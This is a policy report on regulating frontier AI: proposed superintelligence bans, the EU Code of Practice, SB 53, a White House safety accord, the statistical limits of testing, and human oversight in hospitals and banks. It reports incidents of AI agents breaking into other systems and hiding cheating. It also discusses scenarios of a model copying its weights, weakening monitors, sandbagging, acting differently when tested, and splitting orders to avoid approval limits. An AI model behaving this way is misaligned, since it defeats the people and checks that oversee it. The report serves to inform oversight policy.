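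The British draft handles this better, because its test is prior human approval, which an inspector can check in a company's records. But its scope is quite broad, since its list of research activities includes designing specialised chips. The list might also cover software that automatically tunes the settings of a training run, which engineers have used for years. Exempting experiments that use less than a certain amount of computation would spare most university groups while still covering the cases that worry the bill's supporters.

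### The case for prohibition

The main argument for a ban is that a mistake could do irreversible harm. Sobel told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". If he is right, and people could not recover from losing control of such a system, liability and incident reports would come too late, so the law would have to apply before the system exists. A licensing requirement could also apply that early, but it would work only if the licensing authority could reliably tell a safe superintelligence from an unsafe one, which supporters of a ban think nobody can do.

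Some of the people who build these systems agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's safety group, who says superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". It also quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who calls an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. Their statements do not establish how likely a catastrophe is, but they make it harder to dismiss the fear as ignorance of the technology.

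A ban would also slow down a company's rivals, which no company can do itself. The sponsors of the US bill point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or delay development if their models outgrow their safeguards, but complain that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporting a slowdown if other countries slow down too. A national law can meet part of that condition by binding every company on its territory.

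A ban can be temporary. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a group including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". This condition gives researchers a goal and the public a stated reason to revisit the rule. A law based on it would have to say who decides that a consensus exists, because the companies with the most to gain also employ many of the relevant scientists. Congress could also repeal the Sanders-Casar ban, but no official could lift it before then.

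### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that the bill's definitions are vague. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Roll Call's description of the bill gives this some support, as it mentions a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face incident. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which would be far less drastic than a ban.

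Supporters can answer that the sponsors have already tightened the main definition, and that the department could settle doubtful cases by testing. That answer is reasonable for a licence, since a company can ask the department before it spends any money, but weak for a crime that carries 20 years in prison, since people need to know beforehand what is forbidden. The British draft also leaves a penalty unclear, because the clause that sets the fine for ignoring the prescribed precautions refers by mistake to the subsection on the minister's duty to review the evidence. The best solution is probably to use broad terms to decide who needs a licence and to reserve prison for acts that are easy to recognise, such as training a large model without permission or disabling a shutdown control.

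Others worry about lost benefits. In a House of Lords exchange in early 2026, the British government promised to legislate "without stifling innovation" (Westminster Brief, 2026). Sobel and Casar reply that they welcome AI for science and medicine and object to only one kind of system. Their reply is convincing for a ban on superintelligence, if the term is defined narrowly enough, but less so for the pause in the American bill. That pause would stop work on every system above 10^25 operations, including one intended purely for drug discovery. How much the public loses would depend on the length of the pause, which the bill leaves open.

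Another risk is that developers will move abroad. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump frames the same point as a race, telling the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The objection is strongest in a country with few frontier developers. The British draft does not criminalise activities wholly outside the United Kingdom, so a foreign company could train a banned system elsewhere and the danger to Britain would be much the same.

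But a developer could not escape the British draft just by moving its computers abroad. The draft covers any project that does a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational work in the country. A laboratory with researchers in London and a data centre in Texas would probably still be covered unless it moved its researchers too. ControlAI presents the domestic ban as a first step towards an international one. An American ban would do more, because most of the leading developers are there, but it would still not cover developers in China.

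Another worry is that licensing gives whoever grants the licences great power over the industry. An agency could favour companies with friends in government. It could also unintentionally protect the largest developers, since they can best afford the lawyers, auditors and insurance. The G20 governments took a related position on 1 and 2 September, when they endorsed the Carolina Principles. Forkast describes the principles as advising against new AI-specific regulators and in favour of existing rules for each sector.

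Existing regulators mostly oversee how AI is used, so relying on them leaves a gap in the oversight of its development. A bank supervisor can examine a lending system but has no reason to look at a training run in a laboratory. Without a licensing body, a few unelected executives keep the power to decide what gets built. The concern about abuse is still a good reason to limit the licensing agency. It should publish its criteria and reasons, decide within a fixed time, and answer to a court when it refuses a licence. The Sanders-Casar bill includes an advisory board of experts, which would help with technical judgments but could not overrule a department that abused its position.

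Axios notes that some critics see warnings of doom as a form of hype for the AI industry and a distraction from human-scale harms. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a more careful position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

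If they are right, a legislature has more time than the sponsors of the three bills suppose, and should spend more of it helping hospitals, banks and public offices withstand failures. Their argument is weaker for dangers that arise inside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without any slow-moving organisation having to adopt them first. Resilience would have reduced the damage, but it would not have settled whether OpenAI should have been allowed to train the next model. The two approaches are compatible, and a country that is unsure about a ban can begin with resilience at little political risk.

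Neither ban is likely to pass soon. Cappelletti thinks the American bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and even a sympathetic group, the Alliance for Secure AI, declined to endorse it and asked for "a more measured approach". In Britain, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government refused and does not consider a ban the "right approach", but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

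In October, the government proposed one such measure as an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Ministers would learn more about what developers are building, including developers beyond the reach of Sobel's bill, but building it would remain lawful.

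## Setting conditions for release and internal use

The law can let a company build a powerful model and still set conditions for using it. These conditions are usually based on a safety framework, a document in which the developer describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several companies wrote such frameworks before any law required them. The EU, California and New York have since made them a legal requirement, but differ in how much a developer has to prove and who checks the proof.

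A complete procedure has seven steps. The developer identifies a risk, sets a threshold for it, tests the model, adds safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and decides whether to go ahead. Someone else then checks that decision. The EU sets out all seven steps in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

Companies can voluntarily sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that do not sign must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and Nvidia are not on the list. The drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according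 to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### Loss of control under the EU code

Suppose a developer has trained a model that it wants to sell as a coding agent. Its own researchers also want the agent to run their experiments.

The developer cannot decide that loss of control is irrelevant, because it is one of four risks that every signatory to the code must assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer must write scenarios for each risk. For loss of control, the agent might copy its own weights to an outside server, or weaken the company's monitoring software while repairing something else.

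Next, the developer sets thresholds, which the code calls risk tiers. They must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A tier for the coding agent might begin when it completes half of a set of sabotage exercises without alerting the monitors. The developer must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. But the developer chooses its own tiers, so two companies could both follow the code and set very different limits, as long as each can justify its own.

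The tests must be accurate and reproducible, and their results must hold outside the laboratory. Testers have to bring out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it the tools customers would, since a coding agent tested without a command line would look safer than it is. They must also guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of harm, either as numbers or in words such as "moderate". For loss of control, words are probably more honest, because there are no accident statistics to support a percentage.

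Safeguards can include monitoring the model's output, releasing it first to vetted users, and training it to refuse some requests. They must withstand people who try to defeat them, and the developer must test whether they work and whether anyone has bypassed them. Under the code's security rules, possible insider threats include AI models as well as disgruntled employees and spies, so the developer must also run the model in isolated environments that make it harder for the model to copy its weights out.

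When judging the remaining risk, the developer must leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the tests, the tests may have missed something, and the safeguards may fail. It must also give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is one of the code's best provisions because it makes clear when the risk must be reassessed. For example, if the case for the coding agent depends on keeping it off the internet, connecting it reopens the question. The code's weak point is that it lets each developer write its own criteria for "acceptable" risk.

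The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Several people then check the decision. Inside the company, a board committee oversees the process, and an executive who does not run research or products monitors it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this division of responsibilities because it found this area most in need of clarification. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe" to an existing one.

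The exception for similarly safe models is risky when the concern is loss of control. The existing model may have gone on sale before the code appeared and never gone through these steps. The new model qualifies if it scores no higher on quick benchmarks, raises no materially different scenario, and has no known feature that would materially increase the risk. These criteria work fairly well for misuse, where the danger grows with the model's skill. But two equally skilled models may behave very differently when unmonitored, and a quick benchmark will not detect the difference.

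The developer sends the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. No official has to approve the model first. The Commission can still evaluate the model, restrict access to it, or fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as Stan describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

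A developer must also update its report when something undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can be grounds for an update, even if another company built that model. A break-in by one developer's AI agents can therefore require its rivals to review their own models.

### Use inside the company

The code covers a developer's own use of its model, though it is disputed whether the AI Act applies to models that never go on the market. The developer must complete the full procedure only before putting the model on the market and when the report needs certain updates. Until the model goes on the market, the developer can rely on lighter, often automated tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training computation. The researchers in the example could use their coding agent for months if these tests found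 no cause for concern.

This gap is serious because many of the known incidents happened before release. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents too.

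Testing a model for dangerous capabilities involves using it, so some conditions have to apply before the tests begin. A rule could require proof of containment before anyone gives a new model tools, and a full assessment before the model can change the company's code or start training runs. An inspector could use the company's access records to check when the model received each kind of access. A condition based on a vague term such as "extensive internal use" would be much harder to check.

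### Publishing a framework in California and New York

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, and reviews these measures before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally. It must also cover the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. The developer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and send summaries about internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

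SB 53 covers loss of control. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, groups SB 53 with the EU code as rules that require developers to assess and mitigate such threats.

SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to managing risk and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require the company to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must also disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it is not required to use any.

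Holding companies to their own frameworks rewards vague promises. The attorney general can enforce a company's promise to stop if its agent completes half of the sabotage exercises, but can enforce little if the company promises only to "consider appropriate measures". The company can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Supporters of this approach can reply that nobody yet knows the right thresholds, and that a legislature would probably choose bad ones. Publication lets researchers and journalists compare companies, and lawmakers can learn from the differences before writing thresholds into law. This is a reasonable first step for a state with few technical staff, but it does more to inform the public than to give anyone control.

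New York's amended RAISE Act will take much the same approach from January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 went further and prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court applying that rule could have examined the risk itself, as well as whether the company had kept its commitments.

A developer that operates in all three places can write one framework instead of three. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out a single framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53.

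### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems that exceed human abilities.

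Mascellino describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

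The accord had no dates until officials met the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal rules that set a minimum for the controls |
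| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the board meeting only as an aim. As of 6 December, the auditors had no binding deadline for finishing their work.

The order of the deadlines is a problem. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards, and the board committees may meet before any auditor has reported. The standards are also internal. If each company writes its own, an auditor can confirm that the company met them, but that would not show that they are strict enough.

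The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that missed every date would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. Neither the four layers nor the December dates require a company to publish the audit or hold back a model that fails it.

Still, the accord goes beyond existing law by committing Meta and Nvidia, which have not signed the EU code, to an outside audit and by covering training as well as release. The text also acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. To do so, a legislature would have to add at least a common standard, a deadline for the audit and a consequence for failing it.

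### Who should make the decision

Lawmakers can let the developer decide whether to release a model or use it internally and publish its reasons, require an independent auditor to attest to the decision, or require approval from a public body. The EU code combines the first two, since the developer decides but outside evaluators normally test the model. The American bills for charters and licences would require approval from a public body.

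| Who decides | Access for the reviewer | Independence | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, who publishes reasons | Published documents, plus whatever the developer offers | Rests on the company's own staff and board | Mostly inside the company |
| Developer, with an auditor's attestation | The model, its test results and the company's records, by contract or by law | No dependence on the developer for money or future work | Skill in testing models and in auditing organisations |
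| Public body | The same, as a legal right and before release | Protection from industry and from politicians | Its own technical staff, or evaluators it can hire |

Access has to cover both the model, so that evaluators can test what it can do, and the company, so that auditors can check whether it did what it was supposed to do. Samwald and colleagues say evaluators should get extensive access: the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning, past test results, enough computing power and help from engineers. Auditors also need the minutes of the meeting where the release was approved, the warnings staff raised beforehand, and permission to interview those staff alone.

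Independence is harder to secure when the developer chooses and pays the reviewer. The code requires an outside evaluator to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, but does not specify whether an ordinary fee counts. One fee among many probably does not make an evaluator dependent, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one laboratory has a reason to please it. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning the auditor and billing the developer. The auditor should also be free to publish its findings. For evaluators who study a model after its release, the code normally bars the developer from delaying publication by more than 30 business days or retaliating against those who follow the rules. The same protections would be useful for evaluators who study a model before release.

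The code's examples of suitable qualifications for evaluators include a doctorate or equivalent research experience, having designed a widely used test, or three years' work in the field. Few people meet such standards, and the laboratories compete to hire them. Governments also struggle to recruit them. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. They pointed to the UK AI Security Institute, which recruited people from the leading laboratories by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government rates and hiring quickly.

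A public body without such staff would either approve whatever the developer submitted or delay everything. That is a good argument against requiring approval for every new version of a model, but a weaker one for irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of a model that can attack computer networks. A sensible compromise would let developers decide on routine updates provided they publish their reasons, require an audit when a model reaches a new risk tier, and require public approval only for irreversible steps.

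### What a test can prove

All of these arrangements rely on tests, and a passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one. If the coding agent disables a monitor once, the testers know that it does so under at least some conditions. If it never does, they know only that it did not do so on the tasks they tried.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how little a clean record may prove. Suppose the agent does something dangerous with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without an incident is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95 percent level of confidence:

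(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

An agent that completes 1,000 test tasks without a dangerous action could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it could take up to 3,000 dangerous actions daily. Testers would need to see about three million tasks without a dangerous action to show that the rate was no higher than one in a million.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass three million tasks and still be dangerous. The code requires testers to minimise this risk, but running more tests cannot rule it out. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

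A failed test can mislead too. The scenario may have been so artificial that nothing like it would occur in practice, or a software bug may have caused the result. But the developer can repeat the test, study what happened and present an explanation, which it cannot do for a failure that the test never triggered.

The law should make a failed test on loss of control enough to stop a release until the developer has explained the failure or fixed its cause. A pass should count only for the version, tools and setting that the testers examined, and it should expire. The code partly does this by requiring a new report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. It also requires the developer to report all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation, which makes it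 harder to rerun a test until the model passes and report only the last attempt.

Since no test can rule out a dangerous action, a release decision should also depend on limits that work even if testing missed a danger. If the coding agent has no permission to change the monitoring software, its safety depends less on whether it would try. The developer still has to show that the agent cannot obtain that permission, but engineers can check a permission system much more thoroughly than a model's behaviour.

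## Making human oversight work in daily operation

After release, much of the work of controlling an AI system passes to its deployers. The existing staff of a hospital or bank, for example, have to notice when the system goes wrong while also doing their normal work. European law regulates this through the AI Act's articles on human oversight and an older article of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. These rules rely on people catching enough of a system's mistakes to matter when they check its output, but recent experiments suggest that they often don't.

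### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides the work between the provider, which supplies a high-risk system, and the deployer. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The design must enable the people who oversee the system to:

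- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list. A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great damage.

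The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight of an AI system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties do not apply before December 2027.

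Neither article limits how many cases a person may review in an hour or sets a share of errors that reviewers must find. Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. It also treats a bank as meeting the monitoring duty if the bank follows the governance rules in financial services law, even if those rules do not require it to test its reviewers. The provision on automation bias is also weak. It requires only that overseers can remain aware of the problem, so a warning on the login screen might be enough even if it does not change anyone's behaviour.

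### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

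The word "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid, because a company can have an employee click "confirm" at the end. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and broadly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

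The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's last step counted as the decision, companies could circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The applicant would also be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would not know how the score was produced. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

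The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A lender whose staff often depart from the score, for reasons they can explain, might therefore fall outside the ruling, so records of these disagreements are valuable evidence. However, the case involved a score that one company passed to another, and a court would have to extend the reasoning to cover a bank that calculates its own.

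The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, would go further. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* recommends a "presumption of automation" wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, so that the deployer treats the system as if it operated autonomously. One of its examples is a risk-scoring tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

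Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped that change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

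### Approving decisions, supervising and setting limits

A person can oversee an AI system by approving each decision, by monitoring the system with the power to intervene, or by setting limits before it starts. A hospital pharmacy might use all three.

When a system proposes a dose, a pharmacist may have to approve it before a nurse can give it to the patient. This works only if the pharmacist has the time and knowledge to form her own view, even though required approval looks like the strictest form of oversight.

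On a hospital ward, pumps might adjust the flow of a drug automatically while a nurse watches a screen and can take over. The system acts unless someone stops it, so the nurse has to stay alert, understand what is happening and react in time. The Parliament Magazine recounts how this kind of oversight failed in 2018, when a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and it alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

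An AI agent that orders medicines for a pharmacy takes too many small steps for anyone to approve or watch them all. The pharmacist can instead decide in advance which suppliers it may use, ban it from ordering controlled drugs, and require approval for any order above €5,000. This lets her make decisions when she has time to think. But she has to foresee how the agent might get around the rules. Without a daily spending limit, for example, it could split a €50,000 order into ten €5,000 orders that need no approval.

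A separate program should enforce these limits, because the agent may not detect when it has reached them. According to the EDPS, a common false assumption about oversight is that systems will hand difficult cases to people. Even a system that detects its own uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a way for it to hand over the case.

European law fits the first two methods better than it fits preset limits. Article 14's power to override an output suits a pharmacist who approves doses, and its stop button suits a nurse who watches pumps. A provider could count preset limits as a built-in oversight measure, but the article does not mention them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more broadly that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier whose output a human receives, whereas an agent acts on its own output.

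The same work describes two tests that also suit agents. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. "Tracing" requires that behaviour to be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. For the ordering agent, that person is whoever set its limits, so the hospital should record her name and reasons. The work's example of failure on both tests is an Indian ration shop that used the Aadhaar identity system. The system did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible when it denied someone rations.

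None of these methods will reveal a pattern spread over thousands of cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might look for declining accuracy over weeks, and a compliance officer might order retraining in response to patient reports. The second and third layers could also have caught the bank's faulty loan system.

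### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Experts often accept wrong advice on tasks they know well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI product was simulated.

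General training in AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. That group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after statistical adjustment (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 20 points). About 70 percent of participants used the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

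Showing people an AI system's sources may make them more likely to accept its wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and citations. Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when physicians were initially right and the system was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the system, and in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so the comparison does not prove that the citations changed their minds.

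The paper's counts also imply that the system alone was right in about 87.5 percent of the same cases. Using it improved the physicians' answers, but they were still less accurate than the system's own. The test used multiple-choice questions, and decisions in a clinic are less clear-cut. Still, the result raises doubts about any law that relies on the final human decision being the better one.

Other evidence suggests that the conditions of review affect how well people oversee AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI support. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The review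 *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, and that the AI's explanations do not consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Oversight meant to prevent discrimination is difficult because reviewers have preferences too. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI system designed to be fair, and some had advice from a system that used gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which system they had, and that relying on the one that used gender and nationality might lead them to discriminate.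 Participants were equally likely to follow either system. In later interviews and workshops, they said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

Some results are more favourable to human reviewers. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared manual, automated and combined searches for candidates on a real recruitment platform. Human recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI system's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias or none.

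This is a fair objection to the older experiments with online workers. It applies less to the studies of radiologists reading mammograms or physicians diagnosing written cases, although no patient's health depended on their answers. Motivated experts in real jobs probably do better than the worst laboratory figures suggest. But they face longer shifts and rarer errors than participants in a short experiment, and both make it harder to stay alert. A deployer cannot predict from published studies how well its own reviewers will perform, so it has to measure their performance.

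A good interface can help people judge AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice, based on the average judgement of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT, and relying on them shifts part of the oversight from humans to machines.

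### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs to be able to do the work herself to tell when the machine has done it badly, but automation takes away the practice through which she learned. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in industrial plants, where automation left operators to take over in unusual and difficult situations without the routine work that would have prepared them.

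In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to get the answer right when the AI was wrong. They had gained their experience by reading images without such help. A hospital that gives every trainee AI suggestions from the first day may have senior staff in ten years who resist wrong advice no better than beginners do now. The experiment did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show that this will happen, and some trainees may learn faster with a good AI system.

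Deployers can take precautions before that question is settled. They can have staff decide a share of cases before seeing the system's answer, and compare the staff's results from year to year. This takes time, but it preserves their ability to work without the system, which makes the stop button usable.

### Ten thousand decisions a day

Suppose an agency uses a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 2 percent, or 200, are wrong. Its five reviewers each work eight hours without a break, so together they have 144,000 seconds, or 14.4 seconds per decision.

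If reviewers catch half of the 200 errors, 100 remain. But they will also reverse some correct decisions, and reversing only 1 percent of the 9,800 correct ones adds 98 new errors. The total is then 198, so forty hours of work a day have removed a net two errors.

The agency's managers might not notice, because the reviewers override almost exactly as many decisions as the system gets wrong. They override 198 a day, correcting 100 errors and changing 98 correct decisions to wrong ones. A report showing that reviewers overrule the system in 2 percent of cases would look like proof of careful work, although half of the system's errors got through.

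Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*), or *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

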